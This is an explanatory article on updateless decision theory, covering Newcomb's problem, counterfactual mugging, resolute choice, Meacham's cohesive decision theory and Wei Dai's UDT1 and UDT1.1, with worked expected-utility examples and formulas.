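# Updateless Decision Theory and Whether It Leads Agents to Act Disastrously

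## What it means to choose without updating

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories of rational choice that began with a 2009 proposal by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Under most theories of choice, an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person or a computer program) should revise its beliefs as it learns and then do whatever looks best. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything, even when the plan now costs it money and gains it nothing. Updateless agents do better on average in a range of puzzles, most of which involve someone who can predict what the agent will do. Critics say these gains don't justify the rule, because it also leads agents to act absurdly or knowingly against their own interests.

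Whether the critics are right depends partly on what "against its own interests" means, and pinning that down takes some vocabulary.

### Expected utility, acts and policies

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she studies. If she had used the same chance of passing for both options, not studying would have had the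 higher expected utility. The probabilities therefore have to depend on the option, and the two main theories of choice differ on how.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking in the evidence at issue. Updating replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. The new probability of a hypothesis is the prior probability of the hypothesis and the observation together, divided by the prior probability of the observation. Someone who sees a fair coin land tails lowers the probability of heads from one half to zero. Judging something ex ante means judging it by the prior.

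An act is a single thing done on a single occasion. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella" is an act, while "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, and otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four policies, because the agent can assign either action to each observation.

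### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that divides the two main theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if she expected two-boxing.

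| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states conditions that most discussions of Newcomb's problem leave tacit. The predictor cannot see the future. She fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and the agent then has ample time to think. The agent cares only about the money from this episode. Once it takes its choice into account, nothing else it knows, such as that it hated its decision theory course, should change how accurate it expects the prediction to be.

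An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let utility equal dollars. Conditional on one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, and at these stakes would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

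Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice cannot affect what the predictor did earlier, so the probability *p* that the opaque box is full is the same whichever act the agent considers. For every value of *p*, two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so under CDT the agent should take both boxes.

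Schwarz argues for the causal side by imagining a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both boxes whether it is full or empty, so you may as well take both without hearing her advice. One-boxers reply that they are the ones who leave with the million. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than the rest of the plane, but buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. By Neal's count, the argument has now run for fifty-seven years without a consensus.

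A causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out that an agent that follows CDT will gladly accept a binding commitment to one-box that takes effect before the predictor makes her prediction, because at that moment the commitment causes the million to be there. Once the prediction has been made, the same agent without the commitment takes both boxes.

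The two rules look like this when written out, with *x* for whatever the agent has observed, *a* for an act, *U* for utility and *E* for expected value:

- EDT: choose the *a* that maximises *E*(*U* | *x*, *a*).
- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises *E*(*U* | *x*, do(*a*)).

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting the act directly while leaving unchanged everything that the act does not cause. Both rules are updateful, meaning that they pick the best act according to beliefs updated on the observation *x*. An updateless rule chooses a policy π that maximises *E*(*U* | π), which does not include *x*. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls this approach policy selection. The observation still determines which of the policy's instructions the agent carries out, but it plays no part in deciding which policy is best.

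In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so *x* makes no difference, and EDT and CDT disagree only about how acts relate to outcomes. Isolating the effect of updating requires a puzzle in which the agent learns something before choosing.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives an example. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people reliably and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin came up tails, it is asking you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this arrangement, so you could not prepare for it, and you will never meet Omega again.

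| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value ex ante | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The ex ante value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. As in Newcomb's problem, Omega doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is equally accurate for payers and refusers, paying has the higher ex ante value whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

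An agent that follows CDT refuses, since handing over $100 only causes the loss of $100. An agent that follows EDT also refuses, because it already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would be evidence only of being $100 poorer. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic to rule out appeals to the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which a version of you in another branch of reality might have collected the $10,000. A deterministic coin would have landed tails in practically every branch.

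Before the scenario begins, both a CDT agent and an EDT agent would commit to paying. According to CDT, committing before Omega makes its prediction causes Omega to predict payment, so committing has an expected value of $4,950. According to EDT, committing is good evidence that Omega will predict payment, so the expected value is the same. Once Omega has made its prediction, but before the coin is revealed, the CDT agent would no longer commit, because committing can't influence the prediction and carries an even chance of losing $100. The EDT agent would still commit at that point, and would refuse only after learning that the coin landed tails, so its refusal does result from updating.

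A problem like counterfactual mugging can arise without Omega's powers. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe a card game that they call equivalent to it. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward him for stating his true belief. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

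They play once, and Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, then when she hides a high card, Bob would know it is high and say one, and she would lose a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. Before the deal, she would want to commit to never showing her card, but once she holds the low card, she could save 25 cents by showing it.

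### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the contents before choosing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, the predictor puts the million in box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. MacDermott and colleagues state the same rule in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) and use the case to illustrate how observations should affect beliefs.

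An agent looking at two full boxes can take $1,000,000 from box B alone or $1,001,000 from both. CDT recommends taking both. So does EDT, because the agent can already see the million and one-boxing would give no further evidence that it is there. A competent predictor foresees this, so agents that follow either theory almost always find box B empty. The policy "leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full" has the higher expected value before the agent sees the boxes, but an agent who follows it must give up a visible $1,000.

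The wording of the predictor's rule matters more than it seems to. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, lists the four available policies and shows that their fortunes depend on which observation the predictor considers. The one-boxer always takes box B alone and the two-boxer always takes both. The conformist takes one box on seeing the million and both on seeing it missing, and the rebel does the reverse. With a perfect predictor they end up as follows:

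| Policy | Predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing box B full | Predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The rebel goes from the worst outcome to the best. A predictor who tried to fill box B for everyone who will in fact one-box would fail with the rebel, because her prediction would be false whether she filled the box or left it empty. So "the transparent Newcomb problem" is ambiguous until we specify which observation the predictor considers. From here on, it means the version in which she considers the full box.

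The standard verdicts on these puzzles also assume that the agent is sure it is not a simulation. A predictor might work by running a detailed copy of the agent, and the copy could not tell that it was one. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of people would require such a copy, and that CDT then recommends one-boxing in the standard problem, since the choice may cause the million to appear. Dawn Drescher makes a similar suggestion about both CDT and EDT for transparent boxes.

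### Adding up to normality

A decision theory that gives surprising advice about Omega might still give ordinary advice about everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella. The slogan for this idea, "It all adds up to normality," comes from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Quarantine*. LessWrong's *Egan's law* illustrates it with physics, where apples kept falling after general relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, and extends a weaker form of it to ethics, where a theory ought to end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies. The essay *Adding up to normality* distinguishes a strict reading, on which every true sentence of normal language needs a true counterpart in the theory, from a rule of thumb that theories should save the phenomena where they can. It suggests that the strict reading may be incoherent. The rule of thumb is the useful standard for a decision theory, which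 should recommend roughly what sound judgement already recommends in ordinary situations.

There is a large class of cases in which choosing by policy meets that standard automatically, provided that updating and acting on the same prior would have met it. Suppose that the chance of each observation does not depend on the agent's policy, and that what follows an observation depends only on what the agent does there. Then the expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation *x*:

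*E*(*U* | π) = Σ *P*(*x*) · *E*(*U* | *x*, π(*x*))

Each term contains only one of the agent's choices, so the agent maximises the sum by maximising every term separately, which means doing at each *x* whatever looks best given *x*. An updateless blackjack player looks at her cards and plays the hand she has, because what the casino pays on this hand does not depend on how she would have played another. The blogger AlephNeil makes the general point in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) that ordinary updating already solves any game that contains only the player's moves and chance events, provided the player forgets nothing. The two methods give different answers when something in the game depends on what the player would do in a situation she may never reach. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. With transparent boxes,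 the chance of seeing a million depends on what the agent would do on seeing it.

It is less clear how much of ordinary life falls outside the safe class. Bob is not supernatural, and people form expectations about one another all the time.

### Three different complaints

Critics of updateless choice often call its recommendations crazy. That objection can mean several things, and a good reply to one version may not address another.

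A recommendation may simply look odd. For example, the rebel facing a perfect predictor plans to walk away from $1,000 and go home with nothing if the box is empty. This sounds foolish, but the situation never arises, so he loses nothing by having the plan, and the plan is what gets him $1,001,000. Oddness may be a reason to look harder at a theory, but it isn't enough to show that following the theory leads to a loss.

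An agent that pays Omega knows that the coin fell tails and that it will lose $100 and get nothing in return. Paying is bad by the agent's current beliefs, with a value of −$100, although the policy of paying was good before the coin toss, with an expected value of +$4,950. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about which one determines what it is rational to do.

The remaining complaint is that the whole policy is bad because the prior was wrong. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains one being or the other, and the agent must settle on a policy before opening it. If the prior puts the chance of No-mega at 10%, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,455 and a policy of refusing has one of $1,000. If the true chance is 90%, paying is worth $495 and refusing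 $9,000. The policies break even when the chance of No-mega is about 33%. An agent that acts on the mistaken prior therefore chooses a policy that does badly on average over all the boxes it might open. The policy can't be defended on the grounds that it looked good ex ante, because the ex ante view was mistaken.

A prior can also fail by leaving out possibilities. Demski and Garrabrant observe that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but a realistic agent sometimes has to consider possibilities it had never thought of.

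## Acting as one would have bound oneself to act, 1990 to 2010

Since the 1950s, before UDT existed, economists and philosophers had been asking whether an agent should keep to a plan that no longer looks best. The question arises in ordinary sequences of choices, even without a predictor. By 2010 one of these writers had stated an updateless rule under another name.

### Resolute choice

The economist Robert Strotz began the formal study of the question in 1956 with the story of Ulysses, who wants to sail straight home but expects to want to follow the Sirens once he hears them. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), the philosopher Edward McClennen reduces such stories to two choices. An agent can stop now and get a middling outcome, or go on to a second choice between the outcomes she currently ranks best and worst. She knows that by then her ranking of those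 two will have reversed.

A myopic agent sets out for the best outcome, changes her mind on the way and ends up with the worst. A sophisticated agent predicts that she would change her mind, so she either stops at once or pays someone to make the second choice for her. Ulysses is sophisticated when he has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute agent continues to the second choice and takes the outcome she set out for.

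Many decision theorists hold that resolute choice is irrational because it violates separability, the principle that an agent should choose at each point as she would if she faced that choice with no history behind her. McClennen uses their own argument against them. They reject myopia because myopic agents do worse than sophisticated ones. But sophisticated agents do worse than resolute ones, who get the outcome they wanted without paying anyone or restricting their later options. McClennen concludes that if doing worse is a good reason to reject myopia, it is also a good reason to reject separability.

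Resolute choice still falls short of updatelessness. McClennen's agent keeps to a plan only if she has already adopted it and events unfold as she expected, and she may abandon it if she learns something new about the outcomes. Someone who meets Omega without warning has no earlier plan to keep to.

### Assurances and threats

The philosopher David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, starts with an example of two farmers, one of whom has crops that ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help him harvest only if she expects him to help her in return, but he is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing from helping once his own harvest is in. If he always does whatever is best for him from the moment of choice onward, he won't help her. She knows this, so they harvest alone, and both do worse than if they had helped each other.

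Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating badly. He argues that a way of deliberating should be judged by the options it opens up as well as by the acts it selects, and a farmer who would return the favour can sincerely promise to do so. Gauthier applies the same reasoning to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you sincerely intend at that time to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By morning, drinking it can't affect whether you are paid, but Gauthier holds that you should drink it anyway.

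The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) argues that it can be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to make ourselves have it, but still irrational to act on it. Gauthier had already considered this position and found it consistent, but he saw no reason to accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim when another account avoids that.

Gauthier had more trouble with threats. *Devil's bargains and the real world* describes the paradox of deterrence, in which forming a real intention to retaliate may be the best way to prevent an attack, even though retaliating after an attack would only add useless harm. Gauthier had argued in the 1980s that carrying out such a threat can be rational, but in 1994 he largely withdrew the argument. A successful promise leaves the farmer better off even after he has kept it, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it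 has failed. Under Gauthier's revised test, you should keep to a plan only if you still expect doing so to leave you better off than if you had made no such commitment at all. A general policy of threatening can pass this test if the gains from the threats that worked outweigh the losses from carrying out the ones that didn't, but a threat to bring utter disaster on yourself cannot pass it.

One of Gauthier's own examples shows how the test can leave an agent worse off. Suppose that if the farmer returns his neighbour's help, he has a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 units of value and otherwise gets nothing, while harvesting alone gives him 5. Making and keeping a promise to help then has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But if he is unlucky, he would have done better to promise nothing, so under the test he need not keep his promise. His neighbour can foresee that he will return her help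 only if he is lucky. Helping him is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, while not helping is worth 9. She doesn't help him, so he harvests alone and gets 5.

An updateless farmer would keep his word even when unlucky, and so would get her help. After the bad luck, he is like the agent who meets Omega after the coin has landed tails. Gauthier recognized the conflict and concluded that no account of reasons can make a life go best as judged from every point in time. He would not require anyone to follow a plan into a disaster they can see coming.

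### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case that involves neither changing desires, like Ulysses's, nor a need for someone else's trust, like the farmer's. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She may keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

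In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham assigns values to the outcomes. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. She loses 10 units if she is expelled.

| What Eve takes | Apple | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first ten pieces | about 0.999 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| Every piece | 1 | −10 | −9 |

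Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about any one piece will not affect her choices about the others. If she will take only finitely many of the others, taking this one gets her more apple and loses her nothing. If she will take infinitely many, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra apple. Either way she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and, as she can foresee from the start, ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one.

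If there were finitely many pieces, Eve could reason backwards from the last choice. With a thousand pieces, for example, she would refuse the thousandth if she would lose the Garden only by taking them all. She can't reason this way when there are infinitely many pieces, because there is no last one.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve ought to take every piece if she cannot influence her later choices. Resolving to stop after a million pieces would not help, since she could abandon the resolution and the next piece would still be worth having. To make this verdict more plausible, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's welfare. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should say yes, and so should everyone else. They also refuse to call the whole sequence irrational when each choice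 in it is rational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences could not motivate anyone.

They attribute Eve's trouble to her inability to bind herself, that is, to commit irrevocably to a future course of action. If she could, she would commit to taking a million pieces and no more. The commitment would have to be almost perfectly reliable, because if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping and taking each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

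*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave the agent poorer. Philosophers often treat this vulnerability as a symptom of irrational preferences, yet nothing is obviously wrong with Eve's.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises this defence of Eve into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their view.

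Binding here has to mean having extra options, not a stronger will. A strong-willed agent who plans to do what CDT recommends will end up where she would have anyway. If she plans something else and carries it out, she is no longer following CDT. A binding act is more like a button that takes the agent straight to the outcome of some policy. Schwarz describes it as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without deciding anything.

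The principle would excuse many choices. In one example, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

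Updating on the announcement ruins the EDT agent. Before hearing it, she would bind herself to bet on the Yankees, so under the Binding Principle her ruin does not count against EDT.

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is already waiting in the city where she expects him to go. Whichever city he settles on, CDT then favours the other, so his decision is never stable. Some defenders reply that the instability disappears if he can choose by a random device, an option known as a mixed act. Meacham answers that this is a different case, because a man with a coin whose fall Death cannot foresee has an even chance of surviving, while the man in the original story has almost none. How well CDT handles the case with the coin does not show whether it gives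 good advice in the case without one. Nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the grounds that an omniscient agent would have avoided the trouble, and it is equally irrelevant that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself.

He does accept a weaker excuse. If every possible decision theory led agents like Eve to disaster, it would be unfair to hold the disaster against any one of them. But under some theories she stays in the Garden, so the excuse does not apply.

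Binding differs from mixed acts in a way that helps Meacham. An unpredictable coin gives the man a chance of survival that he could not otherwise have had, whereas Eve could already get ten pieces without binding herself, by saying yes ten times and no ever after. Only her decision rule prevents this, and Gauthier had already argued that a person's rationality does not limit what she can do. A defender of Arntzenius and colleagues can still point to the advisers, because Eve only ever chooses whether to take the piece in front of her, never between ten pieces and all of them.

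### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's alternative tells an agent to do whatever she would originally have wanted to bind herself to do, whether or not she could have. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A policy π has a "cohesive expected utility", which he defines as follows:

CoEU(π) = Σᵢ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : π) · *iu*(*w*ᵢ)

Each *w*ᵢ is a possible world, a complete way things might turn out. The function *ic* gives the agent's initial credences, or degrees of belief, so *ic*(*w*ᵢ : π) is her initial credence in *w*ᵢ on the supposition that she follows π. The function *iu* gives her initial utilities. The colon does not specify the kind of supposition. The evidential version uses the probability of the world conditional on her following π, and the causal version uses the probability that following π would bring that world about. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and does what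 it prescribes for her present situation.

This rule is updateless because the agent's current credences play no part in ranking the policies. Meacham's policies, which he calls "comprehensive strategies", assign an act to each combination of current credences, utilities and options, so her current credences only help determine which act the chosen policy assigns. Unlike McClennen's and Gauthier's agents, she needs no willpower or earlier plan. If Omega approaches her without warning, the evidential version of the rule requires her to pay.

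Eve has no best policy, because however many pieces a policy gives her, one more would be better. Meacham therefore allows any policy that comes close enough to the upper limit. If "close enough" means within a thousandth of a unit, Eve must take the first nine pieces and may take or refuse each one after that. This lets her stop, which CDT does not, but it also lets her go on. Since each later piece is part of some acceptable policy, she could switch from one policy to the next and still take them all. Meacham notes that McClennen's and Gauthier's theories are stricter, requiring Eve to stop if she has planned to.

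The first formula depends on what the agent used to believe and want, and she may not remember either. Meacham's second version uses only her current state of mind:

CoEU₂(π) = Σᵢ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) · Σⱼ *ic*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : π) · *u*(*w*ⱼ)

Here *ic*ᵢ is one hypothesis about what her initial credences were, *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) is her current credence in that hypothesis, and *u* gives her current utilities. The inner sum is the value of the policy if that hypothesis is right, and the outer sum averages over the hypotheses. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $100, and she is 80% confident that she initially gave the coin an even chance of landing heads and 20% confident that she was initially certain of tails. Her current certainty that the coin landed tails does not enter the calculation, so the evidential value of paying is 0.8 × $4,950 + 0.2 × (−$100) = $3,940, and she pays.

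### Whose initial credences?

Both formulas need a starting point, and Meacham considers several. Taken literally, *ic* is the first set of credences the agent ever had. He finds this choice arbitrary, since it is hard to see why her first credences should count for more than her latest. For a human being, they would also be the credences of an infant.

Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think there is one correct ur-prior for everybody, while subjective Bayesians think different people may have different ones. A third suggestion, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation.

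The choice can change what the agent should do. In the example of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, paying was the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega was below about 33%. Suppose two people facing Omega now agree about every fact, but one's ur-prior makes No-mega 10% likely and the other's makes it 90% likely. Under cohesive decision theory, the first should pay and the second should refuse. At least one of them has the wrong ur-prior on the objective view, but on the subjective view both may be acting correctly. They would then be right to act differently because of their different ur-priors, even though their evidence has since made that difference irrelevant to their beliefs about the case.

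### "Why obey my initial credences?"

Several people raised a more basic objection with Meacham, asking why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones.

He replies that the complaint begs the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint assumes the theory he disputes. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the cohesive agent already does what is reasonable given her current credences. To anyone who asks instead why we should believe cohesive decision theory at all, he answers that we should believe it to the extent that it gives the right verdicts about cases.

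This answers the complaint as worded, but another version does not assume that anyone should maximise expected utility. People generally trust the better informed of two advisers, whatever theory of choice they hold. The agent facing Omega knows everything her initial self knew, and also that the coin landed tails, so it is unclear why the less informed self should set the policy. She can reply that she uses the old credences only to compare policies, not to judge how the coin landed. That describes the rule accurately but gives her no reason to follow it. Bermúdez (2010) finds a similar gap in resolute choice, arguing that the perspective from which it looks compelling is not one from which it can guide action.

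Meacham's reply also prevents him from defending cohesive decision theory simply by pointing out that its followers do better on average by their initial credences, because the two sides disagree about whether to judge by those credences. He has to argue from verdicts about cases, and he concedes that some of these are counterintuitive. An agent who follows the evidential version leaves the visible $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent, and the other case he mentions is more damaging.

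### The alcoholic and the bar

An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar, but she thinks she is 80% likely to give in and drink if she goes. Suppose an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 0, and an evening of drinking −100.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy: go and do not drink | +10 |
| Policy: stay at home | 0 |
| Policy: go and drink | −100 |
| What she expects if she goes | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−100) = −78 |

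The best policy is to go to the bar and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. EDT recommends staying at home whenever her chance of drinking exceeds 1 in 11, as it does here.

Her mistake comes from the term *ic*(*w*ᵢ : π), which is calculated on the supposition that she follows the whole policy, including the part she expects to abandon. Refusing to update is not the cause, because we can suppose that she was just as likely to drink by her initial credences, in which case going had an expected value of −78 from the start. An agent who ranked policies by her current credences and made the same supposition would also go to the bar, and McClennen would call her myopic.

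This makes the alcoholic's case worse than counterfactual mugging. The agent who pays Omega can say that her policy was a good bet before the coin toss. The alcoholic can't defend her choice this way, because she never expected going to the bar to turn out well.

An obvious repair is to treat her later drinking as something that may happen outside her control, and to rank only the choices she can make now. Then she stays at home. But the original problem returns if agents treat all their later choices this way. Eve can also predict that she will take the remaining pieces of apple, and if she treats that as beyond her control, she will take this piece too.

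The theory therefore has to distinguish between later choices that the agent's decision rule governs and lapses that it doesn't. McClennen makes roughly this distinction for resolute choice. He sets aside the reading of the Ulysses story in which the Sirens overpower Ulysses's will, as an addictive drug might, and he grants that the case for resoluteness weakens when an agent doubts her capacity to choose rationally. When Meacham asks whether a decision theory would recommend its own adoption, he excludes agents who expect to deviate, but his formulas don't include this exclusion.

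An example of Schwarz's shows that judging whole policies can also make an agent too pessimistic. The left-hand door leads to a box containing $7. The right-hand door leads to a black box and a white box, and you may take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which of the two you would take and has put $10 in that one and nothing in the other. If you have no idea which you would take, going right will still get you $10, because the box you take will be the one with the money. But the causal value of the policy "go right and take the black box" is only $5, since there is an even chance that the money is already in the white one. The same goes for "go right and take the white box". Under the causal version of cohesive decision theory, you therefore go left for $7. Under the evidential version, you go right, because if you take the black box, the money is in it.

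## Wei Dai's theory and its revisions, 2009 to 2017

Meacham's cohesive decision theory has an evidential and a causal version because he left open what it means to suppose that an agent follows a policy. Wei Dai reached a third answer by asking what program to put into an artificial intelligence (AI). He treated the agent as a program and asked what would follow if the program returned one output rather than another. He described the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own "timeless decision theory" soon.

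### UDT1

In Dai's theory, the agent runs a program *S*, which takes an input *X* containing all the agent's memories and sensory data and returns an output *Y*. If *S* returned a different output on *X*, the difference would show up in every program that runs *S* on *X*, and in any program that runs a different subroutine which always gives the same output as *S*. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. A predictor who accurately works out what *S* would do is running something like such a subroutine, so her prediction is a logical consequence of the output even though the output doesn't cause it.

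The physical universe is also a program, and *S* runs somewhere inside it. A program's execution history is the full record of what happens when it runs. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it keeps a list of candidates. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible list of histories, with one history for each candidate program.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact definitions. Besides the possible inputs, outputs and histories, a programmer has to supply the utility function *U* and a "mathematical intuition" *M*. Writing *h* for a list of histories, *M*(*X*, *Y*, *h*) is the probability that the world programs would run as *h* describes if the algorithm returned *Y* on receiving *X*. For each output, the algorithm computes

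EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *h*) · *U*(*h*)

where the sum runs over every *h*. It returns the output with the highest total. This is the theory that Dai later called UDT1.

The algorithm uses its input to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. It still considers the worlds in which it would have received some other input. In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent starts with $100. On tails, the world program runs *S* on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if *S* returns "pay". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of that same output and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". So even after the agent has seen tails, it counts the effect of its output on both runs. If Omega is never wrong, paying leaves the agent with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays.

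In another of Dai's examples, his theory gives the same answers as ordinary updating. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic score rewards accuracy. Its first answer is 1/2. Suppose the first ball is red. Runs that began with a white ball never give *S* the input "red", so they add the same amount to the total whatever *S* returns now. In the runs that began with red, the next ball is red four times in nine, so the best answer is 4/9, which is also what a Bayesian would say after updating.

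Dai left two large questions open: where the mathematical intuition comes from (the problem of logical uncertainty) and how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### Two copies and UDT1.1

In 2010 Dai found a simple problem that UDT1 can get wrong. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

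Copy 1 needs to know what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If its mathematical intuition is that the copies will choose the same option, A and B both look worthless. If its intuition is that they will choose differently, both options look worth $10, so it breaks the tie by some rule, such as taking the first option alphabetically. Copy 2 reasons and breaks the tie the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

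Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs, which are policies. In McAllister's notation, *M* now takes a mapping *f* in place of an input and an output:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *h*) · *U*(*h*)

The algorithm finds the best mapping, *f*\*, and only then reads its input *X* and returns *f*\*(*X*). Here it compares four mappings.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
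|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows still tie, but breaking the tie now determines what both copies do. Because the copies run the same program, they choose the same row. If they choose the third row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

A programmer can build a UDT1 agent that passes this test, because McAllister's definition puts no restriction on *M*. The programmer could supply an intuition on which copy 1 gets paid only for choosing A and copy 2 only for choosing B. Each copy would then choose correctly, and the intuition would be accurate. But the programmer would have to solve the problem first and write the answer into *M*, whereas UDT1.1 finds the answer by searching.

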